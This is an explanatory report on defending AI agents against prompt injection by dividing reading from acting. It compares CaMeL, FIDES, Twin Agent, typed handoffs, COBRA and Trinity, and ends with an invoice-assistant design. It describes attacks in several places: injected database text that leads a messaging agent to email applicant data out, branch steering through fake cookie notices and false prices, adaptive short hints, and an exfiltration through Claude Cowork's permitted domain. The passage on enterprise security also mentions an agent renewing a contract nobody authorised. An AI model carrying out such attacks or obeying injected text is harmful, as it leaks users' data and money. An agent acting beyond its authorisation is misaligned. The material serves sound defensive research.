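| Model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA without policies | ELBA with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
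| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Garby and colleagues saw the same pattern in the banking tasks, where CaMeL completed half as many with the policy checks on. Without the checks, CaMeL still protects the plan, but an attacker who controls the meeting notes can again have Bob's document sent elsewhere. CaMeL's higher completion rates are therefore for a configuration that doesn't protect the arguments of its tool calls. An agent written in LLMbda, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included one.

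Costa and colleagues tested how much hiding text behind variables helps once an agent has policies. These are their results with GPT-4o, leaving out attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful:

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Banking tasks completed | 99% | 38% | 53% |
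| Slack tasks completed | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70% | 73% | 41% |

The policies stopped the attacks even in the ordinary agent, but they also blocked much of its work, because one untrusted email made its whole context untrusted. FIDES restored some of that work by keeping such text out of the context. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Without policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could open hidden text and then act on it.

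Separating the agents lowers task completion less when the models are better. In 76 percent of the tasks that an ordinary agent completed and PFI didn't, the trusted agent had incorrectly used the data IDs or its requests to the untrusted agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

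The systems also need more computation. For the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an ordinary agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). PFI took 63 percent longer per task. But the quarantined model can be smaller than the planner and may run on the user's own machine, in which case the company providing the planner never receives the user's emails.

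AgentDojo is now too easy to show how much the newest models gain from CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, none of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, though they don't take this as proof that the model would resist stronger attacks. The best argument for the strict division is that it protects the plan whether or not the model recognises an attack.

An attacker can still influence what the user reads. A hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and no policy on tool calls will detect this. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a milder case with TACIT, which enforces similar rules on a single agent and completes about as many tasks as CaMeL. The user asked for a room in one hotel, and an attacker had added a recommendation for another hotel to its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but included the recommendation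 when it quoted the reviews. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, although the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

### Agents that instruct other agents

Many systems use one agent to coordinate several specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One agent could query the database and another could send messages. The researchers placed an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of all job applicants.

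The coordinating agent's plan didn't change, because its planner never saw the database. But its program inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

OpenSMTPD failed in a similar way when it passed along a stranger's address as data and a shell later ran part of it as a command. Each agent followed its own rules, but the next agent trusted text that the previous one had treated as untrusted.

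Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Similarly, qmail-queue reads the envelope and the message from separate channels.

Across five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Switching to multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points. The current version of multi-CaMeL also has CaMeL's problem with skipped steps, so its interpreter could miss some instructions that depend on untrusted data.

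### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

The strict division works best when the user's request already determines the steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right tool calls or the answer depend on what the agent finds. For example, a user might ask an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list. A planner that can't read the list doesn't know whether it will need to send an email, pay a bill or book a room. By their count, such tasks make up 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks, but over 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

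A plan can include branches for situations the planner expects. Maria's agent might have one branch for questions about delivery dates and another for parcels sent to the wrong address. The quarantined model reads the email, and its answer determines which branch runs. A stranger's email can then trigger the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, but it can't add a new one. The possible harm depends on what the planner wrote into the branches.

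They tested such planning with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the divided version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The second figure holds only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

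Branch steering worked against these agents. Nearly every task in a web browser includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. A policy could hardly have prevented this, because the tool call was only a click at certain coordinates, which might close a notice or open a malicious page.

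If something happens that the planner didn't expect, the agent should stop or ask the user, but it may continue without noticing. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, when some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, they returned data for a similar one. The coordinating agent's program had been set in advance, and it used the wrong data as if it were right.

FIDES can handle some data-dependent tasks by slightly relaxing the strict division. The quarantined model may answer a question with yes, no, or an item from a fixed list, and the planner may read that answer before choosing the next tool.

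## What can safely pass from the reader to the actor?

Many tasks require passing the actor some information from a stranger's text. To answer an emailed question about a late delivery, Maria's agent needs the email's topic and the order it concerns. The yes-or-no answers that FIDES allows convey very little, while a written summary can convey almost anything. Between these extremes, an interface that passes more information also gives an attacker more ways to influence the actor.

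The table orders the interfaces from loosest to tightest. It assumes the attacker fully controls the reader, since the reader is a model that processes the attacker's text.

| Interface | What the actor might receive | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | A paragraph about the email | Write instructions of any length to the actor |
| Structured text with free-text fields | Sender, subject, summary, requested actions | Write the same instructions inside a field |
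| Short hint | One sentence of at most 100 characters | Write a short instruction or a false claim |
| Choice from a fixed list | "Delivery date", "wrong address" or "other" | Make the actor follow the wrong procedure |
| Number | Order 4471 | Name another customer's order |
| Yes or no | Whether the email is about a delivery | Give the wrong answer |

### Free-text summaries

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) divided an OpenClaw agent into a reader and an actor. The reader sees the emails, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can fetch that summary and send email, but never sees the original messages. The harness doesn't give the reader a tool for sending email, so injected text can't make the reader send any.

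Their attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge with 461,640 submitted attempts to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the challenge and tried them on an undivided OpenClaw agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Only 649, or 2.83 percent, still worked. They then replayed those 649 against three other versions of the agent, two of which had to write the summary in JSON, a standard text format with named fields.

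| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided agent | 649 | 100% |
| Undivided agent with a JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor with a free-text summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with a JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

Isolation stopped far more attacks than JSON formatting did. In the undivided agent with JSON, the model that reads the attack can still send email. The difference was largest when the attacker wanted the agent to send out budget figures. In that scenario, 28.3 percent of attacks succeeded against JSON alone, and none succeeded against either divided version.

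These numbers are weak evidence of how the divided agent would fare against an attacker who knows how it is divided. Participants in the challenge faced a single agent, so they wrote instructions for a model that could both read and send email. In the divided agent, those instructions reach a model that can't carry them out. An attacker who adapted would write a message for the actor and get the reader to copy it into the summary. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test this, but they found injected content in 63.7 percent of the summaries in the version with both defences. The actor ignored that content, but it shows that an attacker's message could reach the actor through the summary.

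The 100 percent for the undivided agent may overstate how reliably these attacks work, because Cheng and Tsao selected them for having worked before. A model's output varies between runs, so some might have failed on a second try even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao also give no figures for how well the divided agents handled ordinary mail.

### Structured text with free-text fields

The JSON summary had fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. With a format like this, the harness can tell where each field begins and ends, as qmail's programs can with its internal format. That protects the harness's parser, but the actor is a model that reads the sentences inside the fields. A field for action items may even make the actor more likely to do what the text there requests.

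Cheng and Tsao argue that the format removes the persuasive wording around an injected instruction. This works if the reader writes an accurate summary, but a reader under an attacker's control can put that wording back into any free-text field.

They also wrote a filter that searches the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. In the experiment, the filter only recorded what it found and let every summary through, so that they could measure how much injected content reached the summaries. Blocking the flagged summaries would stop careless attacks, but an attacker could evade the filter by changing the wording.

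### Short hints

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, restrict the length of the message instead of its format. They had observed that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, whereas an actor often needs only one fact to choose its next step. Their design pairs two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and the Safe Agent acts but can't read the untrusted text. When they fix a bug that a stranger has reported, each step works as follows:

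1. The Explore Agent reads the bug report and the record of everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It decides which command it would run next, and whether the Safe Agent already knows enough to choose the same one.
3. If the Safe Agent is missing something, the Explore Agent writes a hint of at most 100 characters. The hint should state a fact from the report, without guesses or repetition. Otherwise it sends nothing.
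4. The harness shortens or blocks hints that are too long. A separate model checks each hint for prompt injection and blocks suspicious ones.
5. The Safe Agent chooses a command, the harness runs it, and both agents see the result.

The hint can be short because the two agents share almost all their information. It only has to supply what the Safe Agent lacks for its next decision, such as the fact that a crash happens when a date is missing, rather than summarise the bug report. The idea comes from residual coding, which video compression uses to store only the difference between a predicted picture and the real one.

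Hu and colleagues tested the design on 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. They injected instructions to change or delete an unrelated file. On AgentDojo, they allowed hints of 200 characters.

| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
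| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Divided, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

All of Twin Agent's success on SWE-bench Lite comes from the hints, because an actor that learns nothing about the bug fixes nothing. On AgentDojo, the score on the Slack tasks dropped from 90.5 to 66.7 percent, but gains on other tasks made up for this in the overall figure. CaMeL's result is somewhat low because Hu and colleagues gave it three attempts at each plan instead of ten. With ten, it completes about 35 percent. Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent.

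Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for the divided agent. They had a model write and revise hints of up to 100 characters, looking for ones that might make the Safe Agent change or delete the file. Then they added instructions to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to pass on such a hint word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time, so it makes sense to assume that the attacker controls the reader.

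None of the 20 hints that Hu and colleagues had prepared made the Safe Agent do the damage in its next command. Over complete runs, however, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 tasks (4.7 percent of the 232) the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. When they repeated these 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked again. This is only partly reassuring, because a stranger can file many bug reports and so try the attack many times.

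In the failure they describe in detail, the hint was worded as a bug report rather than a command. It falsely stated that a file failed to load because a certain string was missing from its end. The Safe Agent inspected the file, searched for evidence and then made the change. Its instructions told it to treat hints as background information and never as commands, but the attacker only needed it to believe a false statement.

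The length limit lets a developer choose how much risk to accept. In a smaller test with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints raised both task completion and the success rate of attacks. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and their defence depends on effective short injections remaining hard to write.

### Lists, numbers and yes-or-no answers

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) remove free text from the interface in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (earlier titled *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*). In their design, the reader may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the programmer wrote in advance. A collection of these values is called a handoff.

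An attacker can't write a sentence in a true-or-false value or add one to the programmer's list of options. A long list of numbers could spell out a message letter by letter, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A single number with no upper limit could also encode a text of any length in its digits, but a score from 0 to 10 can't encode much.

Their most demanding example is an agent that fixes bugs:

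1. Before the run, the harness numbers all the files in the software project.
2. The reader gets the bug report and its own copy of the code, where it can run commands and attempt a fix. It then produces a handoff with one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix, and a short list of places in the code. For each place it gives a file number, the first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the suspected source of the bug.
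3. The harness replaces the file numbers with file names.
4. A planner that has never seen the bug report studies the handoff and a clean copy of the code. It writes three plans in ordinary language.
5. A judge, which is another model, reads the bug report and the reader's attempted fix, compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one.
6. The actor receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and edits a clean copy of the code.

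The judge has read the stranger's text, but it can only choose among plans that the planner wrote without seeing that text. The actor therefore gets a detailed explanation in ordinary language, none of it written by the stranger. The actor also sees the project's file names as text, so this approach assumes that strangers can't choose those names.

A choice among 52 categories conveys at most log₂ 52, or about 6 bits. A hint of 100 characters, each chosen from 95 letters, digits and symbols, can convey 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

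Jacob and colleagues also built an agent that shops online and one that schedules meetings by email:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

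The restriction doesn't hurt performance when the actor needs only a few numbers or time slots. Bug reports explain problems in words, and much of that explanation doesn't fit into the handoff, so the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer bugs. Twin Agent showed no such drop with the same model on a similar set of bugs, but it let some adaptive attacks through. Handoffs also take work to design, and Jacob and colleagues did considerable testing before they settled on the one for bugs.

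The shopping agent comes close to Bernstein's standard, under which an attacker gains nothing by taking over a part. Its reader scores each customer review separately, from 0 to 10, on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The actor uses the median of each score. A malicious review can make the reader return a 10, but so can an enthusiastic fake review, and neither changes the scores of other reviews. The scheduling agent's reader returns the time slots that the other person suggests, and that person may suggest any slot anyway.

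The bug-fixing agent is further from this standard. An attacker could get the reader to report a working login check as faulty conditional logic, and the actor might then loosen the check. The attacker can't dictate the new code, and could make the same false claim openly in a bug report. But a human programmer could judge the claim by the report's wording, whereas the actor sees only a category and some line numbers. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection, so the zeros in the table don't cover it.

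### False values in the correct form

Suppose a shopping agent plans to buy an item if its price is at most 50 dollars. The item costs 80, but an advertisement on the page displays a price of 45, and the reader returns 45. This is a valid number and the harness compares it correctly, so the agent buys the item, which is another case of branch steering.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks of this kind work across 101 tasks, ranging from bank transfers to changes in a patient's medication. The attacks succeeded in 94.4 percent of cases against an ordinary agent that operates a computer and in 89.5 percent against one whose planner never sees the screen, so hiding the screen from the planner gave little protection.

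Asking other models to confirm the reader's answer doesn't solve the problem either. Foerster and colleagues tried this, but an attacker could slightly alter an advertisement's pixels and mislead the reader without alerting the checking models.

COBRA, the system that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, sets limits on each branch of the program before the agent reads anything. The planner writes the whole program, and another call to the same model lists the websites, tools and values that each branch may use. If the task depends on a critical value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it. Ordinary software then compares every outgoing web request and tool call with these limits. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it completed 97 percent as many of the benchmark's harmless tasks as the divided agent without limits. The drop from an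 undivided agent was larger, with Claude Sonnet 5 completing 51.0 percent of 361 general computer tasks on its own and 38.8 percent in COBRA.

The limits have to be narrow to be useful. On another benchmark, a list of permitted websites stopped all 5 attacks that sent the agent to a different site, but none of the 14 that misused a permitted site. When COBRA also had a description of each site's operations, such as posting a comment, it stopped all 19 attacks.

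COBRA's perfect score doesn't account for lies that lead to permitted actions, because Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, gives an example in which a banking agent has a list of known billers, but an injection can still make it pay one of them a second time. COBRA also can't judge the meaning of a free-text comment, or enforce a price limit if the price appears only on the screen and not in the request that places the order.

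Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a plan that sends out a 1 or a 0 depending on the reader's answer. If the reader has access to private notes, an attacker can learn one fact about the notes from each run.

### What happens to the value afterwards

OpenSMTPD passed a stranger's address between its processes in well-formed messages, and the address caused harm later, when a shell interpreted it. A developer who checks an agent's interface therefore also has to trace each value to every program or model that will use it.

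The scheduling agent shows how easy it is to miss a path from the reader to the actor. Its reader stores a description of the meeting under a name, so that the actor can't read the text, and the harness copies the description into the user's calendar. But the actor reads the calendar when it schedules the next meeting. Unless the harness tracks where the description came from, the stranger's text then reaches the actor as part of the user's own data. Jacob and colleagues tested separate email threads, each about one meeting, so their tests wouldn't reveal a delayed attack.

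A type such as "text" or "name" gives little protection for the same reason. A harness can confirm that a name contains only letters and spaces, but many instructions also contain only letters and spaces. The type has to rule out anything the receiver could interpret as an instruction, which depends on the receiver. For example, a file number is harmless to a model, but the file name that replaces it might not be.

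If the actor runs commands, the shell is another receiver. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can request an operation by naming its type and giving each argument separately, with the full path of every file, so the software that approves requests never has to parse shell syntax. Each approval covers one use of the exact bytes that will run. This prevents the kind of mismatch that made SMTP smuggling possible.

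### A planner that reads but cannot act

In the designs with a quarantined reader, the planner can use privileged tools and gets at most a restricted message from the reader. Bhattarai and Vu propose the opposite arrangement, which they call Trinity. Its planner reads the untrusted emails and documents in full but can't use any privileged tool. It can only propose actions from a fixed list, such as reading a document or sending an email. An ordinary software gate allows or denies each proposal, and a worker with the necessary privileges carries out the approved ones.

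The interface here is the proposed action, much like the requests that OpenSSH's monitor checks.

Because Trinity's planner reads the stranger's text, it can handle tasks that don't fit a fixed plan, such as working through a to-do list. But an attacker who takes over the planner can choose any sequence of actions, recipients and contents that the gate permits.

Protection therefore depends entirely on the gate's rules. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, hidden text in a document instructs the planner to email a secret key to an attacker. The planner may propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is labeled confidential. The gate would not stop a reply that gives a customer the wrong delivery date, since the action, recipient and data are all permitted. Bhattarai and Vu say that Trinity prevents forbidden actions but not harmful uses of permitted ones.

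Stricter rules would catch more but also interrupt more work. Under one of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules, an agent whose latest input was untrusted needs the user's confirmation before it reads confidential data. If Maria's company treated its order records as confidential, she would have to approve a lookup for nearly every customer email.

Bhattarai and Vu report no experiments with Trinity. Their targets for a future test include no forbidden actions and a loss of less than 10 percent in task success. The second target looks ambitious, because CaMeL completed less than half as many Slack tasks with its policies on as with them off.

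Trinity also requires a choice of interface. Its worker receives labelled summaries or extracted fields instead of the original documents. If the worker is a model, a free-text summary again lets the attacker's text reach the privileged component, and only the gate can stop that text from causing an action. The gate helps only if it remains ordinary software. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites an industry analysis warning that the division between proposing and approving breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another.

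## How would an email-handling agent be built on these rules?

Suppose a company that buys parts from about forty suppliers wants an assistant to read the suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders, draft replies and queue payments. The quickest way to build one is to give a single model access to the mailbox, the order database and the bank. Two rules of thumb help a developer decide whether that is too dangerous.

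### When an agent needs dividing

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can get an agent with all three to collect private data and send it to the attacker. The invoice assistant would have all three, because it could look up what the company pays each supplier, read email from outside and write replies. EchoLeak showed that an agent can leak data even without a tool for sending email.

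The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison noted in *Prompt injection* (2025). An assistant that pays a false invoice does harm without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers this case. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should either start a new session with an empty context partway through or have its actions approved by a person or another reliable check.

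Meta applies the rule to an email bot. The developer could let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have a person check its messages. For invoices, limiting the bot to trusted senders is weak protection because attackers sometimes break into suppliers' accounts, and without private data the bot can't match the invoices. A person could check everything, but would then do much of the work the assistant was meant to save.

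Willison liked the rule but objected to a diagram in which Meta had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe", because such an agent can do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that "sensitive systems" includes every system that matters, so an agent without access to them could change only something like a test environment. This answers the objection, but developers then have to decide correctly which systems matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". It adds that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that the rule fails if users confirm actions without reading them.

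Starting a new session has a drawback too. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that emptying the context is secure but makes the agent less useful, because it forgets what it has learned. If the agent carries a summary into the new session, that summary may include a stranger's instructions.

Both rules assume that models can't reliably resist prompt injection. Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to them. Against most of the defences, more than 90 percent of the attacks succeeded. Newer models do better. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026), Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal its secret. He still advises against relying on a model's resistance where an injection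 could do irreversible damage. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the invoice assistant should be divided.

### The components

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would process invoices. In its example, an agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Conventional software would have stopped because the renewal didn't fit its rules.

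Matching invoices follows fixed steps, so the design below uses models only to read and write and leaves every decision about money to ordinary code. The design is an untested illustration.

| Component | Input | Tools | Credentials | Account | Permitted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher (code) | The invoice mailbox | Read mail | Read-only mailbox token | fetch | One file per email, and the sender's address |
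| Reader (model), new for each email | One email with its attachments | None | None | An unused user ID each time | Type of email, order number, amount |
| Matcher (code) | The reader's three values, the sender's address, order and delivery records | Look up orders, request a payment or a draft | Read-only database login | match | Order number and amount, or order number and a result from a fixed list |
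| Payment service (code) | Order number and amount | Queue a payment | Bank token that can queue payments but not release them, read-only access to orders and bank details | pay | "Queued", or a reason for refusal from a fixed list |
| Drafter (model) | The result, with the order's dates and amounts | None | None | draft | A short reply |
| Review page (code) | Drafts, queued payments, refused cases with the original email | Send a reply, release a payment | The bookkeeper's own login | review | What the bookkeeper approves |

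The reader's output has a fixed format. The type is "invoice", "payment question", "delivery notice" or "other", the order number has at most six digits, and the amount is a decimal number below a set limit. The harness discards anything else, so none of the values it accepts can contain a sentence.

The harness starts a separate reader for each email and stops it as soon as it has an answer. If one model read the whole morning's mail, a supplier could mislead it by writing that all the other invoices were duplicates. The code that extracts text from PDF files also runs inside the reader's process, since such code often has memory bugs. As with Bernstein's confined picture decoder, an attacker who takes over the process finds only their own email there.

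The two models need to reach the company that runs them, which normally requires a key. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the key to each request, so the agent never has it. Here the proxy would accept only requests to run the model, and the operating system would block every other connection.

The payment service takes the bank account from the company's own supplier records, which it can read but not change. It checks the order and the amount even though the matcher has already done so, because OpenSMTPD's parent process showed what can happen when a privileged part carries out whatever it receives. OpenAI likewise recommends enforcing payment limits in the payment action itself. The service keeps a total for each order, so it refuses the second payment if a supplier sends the same invoice twice.

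The drafter never sees the email. Its input also leaves out product descriptions, because employees may have copied them from a supplier's catalogue. The review page addresses each reply using the company's records and ignores any address in the email. The page shows original emails as plain text and loads no images.

### Three emails

The first email is an honest invoice for 500 steel brackets at 2.40 dollars each.

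1. The fetcher saves the email as a file and records the sender's address.
2. A new reader returns "invoice", 2093 and 1,200.00.
3. The matcher finds order 2093. The price is 1,200 dollars, the sender's address belongs to the supplier, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, and nobody has paid yet. It passes 2093 and 1,200.00 to the payment service.
4. The payment service repeats the checks, looks up the supplier's bank account and queues the payment.
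5. The drafter writes a confirmation. The bookkeeper sends it and releases the payment with the rest of that day's batch.

The second email looks the same, but its PDF contains hidden instructions to use a different bank account and to send the company's price list to an outside address. Even if the reader obeys completely, both instructions fail because it has no field for a bank account, no access to the price list and no tool for sending email.

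An attacker who takes over the reader can still make it return any type, order number and amount that fit the format. If the attacker also forged a supplier's address, they could get that supplier's delivered order paid before the real invoice arrived, but the money would go to the supplier. This comes close to Bernstein's standard of making a takeover harmless, because the attacker could have got the same three values from a reader that was working normally by sending it an ordinary false invoice.

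The third email contains a false amount but no injection. The supplier charges 1,500 dollars for the brackets, and the reader correctly returns 1,500.00. Dividing the agent doesn't help here, but the matcher catches the false amount by comparing it with the order and sends the case to the bookkeeper.

Records don't settle every such case. If a technician bills nine hours for repairing a machine, the order may list only an hourly rate, so somebody has to know how long the repair took.

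| What a sender might attempt | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Have money sent to a new bank account | Stopped | The interface has no field for it |
| Obtain the company's prices | Stopped | The reader can't access them or send email |
| Influence how the assistant reads another supplier's invoice | Stopped | Each email has its own reader |
| Have the company pay an order early | Limited | The payment can't exceed what the company owes the supplier |
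| Cause a wrong reply | Limited | It can go only to an address on record, after the bookkeeper has read it |
| Charge more than the agreed price | Needs a check against records | The price in the order |
| Charge for goods that never arrived | Needs a check against records | The warehouse's delivery record |
| Charge for too many hours | Needs a person | Someone who knows about the work |
| Renew a contract that nobody ordered | Needs a person | Someone with authority to sign it |
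| Persuade the bookkeeper to change the bank details | Needs a person | A call to the phone number on record |

The last attempt targets the bookkeeper rather than the software. She sees in full any email that the reader classifies as "other", and a convincing message about a new bank account may deceive her even though it couldn't affect the payment service. The assistant should therefore have no function for changing bank details, and the company needs a separate procedure for changing them.

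### What current harnesses do

Most protections in widely used harnesses limit the damage an agent can do after it has read a stranger's text. Few keep that text away from the model that takes actions, and none of the four agents Pirch and colleagues tested had such a protection. Protections in hosted products and coding agents vary somewhat more.

**Separate contexts** come closest to dividing reading from acting. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code, its agent for programmers, fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads the page and returns only its answer to the main model. That answer is free text, however, so a malicious page can try to get its instructions repeated there. Claude Code can also hand a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context that returns only a final result. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code's tools states that a subagent has every tool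 available to subagents unless the developer restricts them, so an unrestricted subagent that reads a stranger's email can act on it directly.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that subagents can isolate untrusted content and return structured facts, but that this creates a new route for injection if the main agent trusts their output more than other tool results.

Even within one company, not every product uses this separation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for developers building their own agents, gives the acting model the full text of a page. Crush, an open-source coding agent, offers both methods. Its file *agentic_fetch.md*, which describes the tool with a separate reader, recommends the ordinary fetch tool for raw content because that tool is "faster and cheaper".

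Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that restricts where they can write and which sites they can reach. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, and Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for an agent that runs unattended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Google's personal agent Gemini Spark gets a new virtual machine for every task, according to the Google announcement that Willison quotes. This separates tasks, but within a task the same agent may still read an email and act on it.

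**Keeping credentials outside the sandbox** stops an attacker from stealing them but not from using them through the agent. Google says Spark never has direct access to its user's credentials, and Cowork keeps them in the computer's credential store. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy adds the user's credential for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proxy also refuses some operations, such as deleting a branch of a project. A developer can go further with a custom tool that makes the authenticated request outside the agent's environment. The payment service is such a tool, and its protection comes from accepting only two numbers.

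**Network limits** make it harder to send data out. Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which it needs to work. Researchers placed a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to their own Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was on its list of permitted domains. Anthropic now regards permitting a domain as permitting everything an agent can do there. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT also restricts outgoing requests, but OpenAI acknowledges that a prompt injection can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong.

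The protection that approval prompts give depends on how carefully people read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of prompts. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts got past it. Two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that worked about 80 percent of the time. Claude ran downloaded code without detecting that the code would load a malicious file.

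These figures suggest that a model reviews better than a tired person, but OpenAI advises never relying on such advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically. In the invoice design, a missed warning matters less because neither the bookkeeper nor a model can send money to an unknown account through the assistant. Her attention is still limited, so the review page should show few cases, each with the payee, the amount and the reason it needs a decision.

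### Costs

A hundred invoices need a hundred separate readers, each with the same standing instructions, whereas an undivided agent could read them all in one session. Using separate readers costs more and takes longer, but a small model can probably extract three values, and a supplier who expects payment within thirty days won't notice a one-minute delay. The delay matters more for an assistant that answers customers in a chat window.

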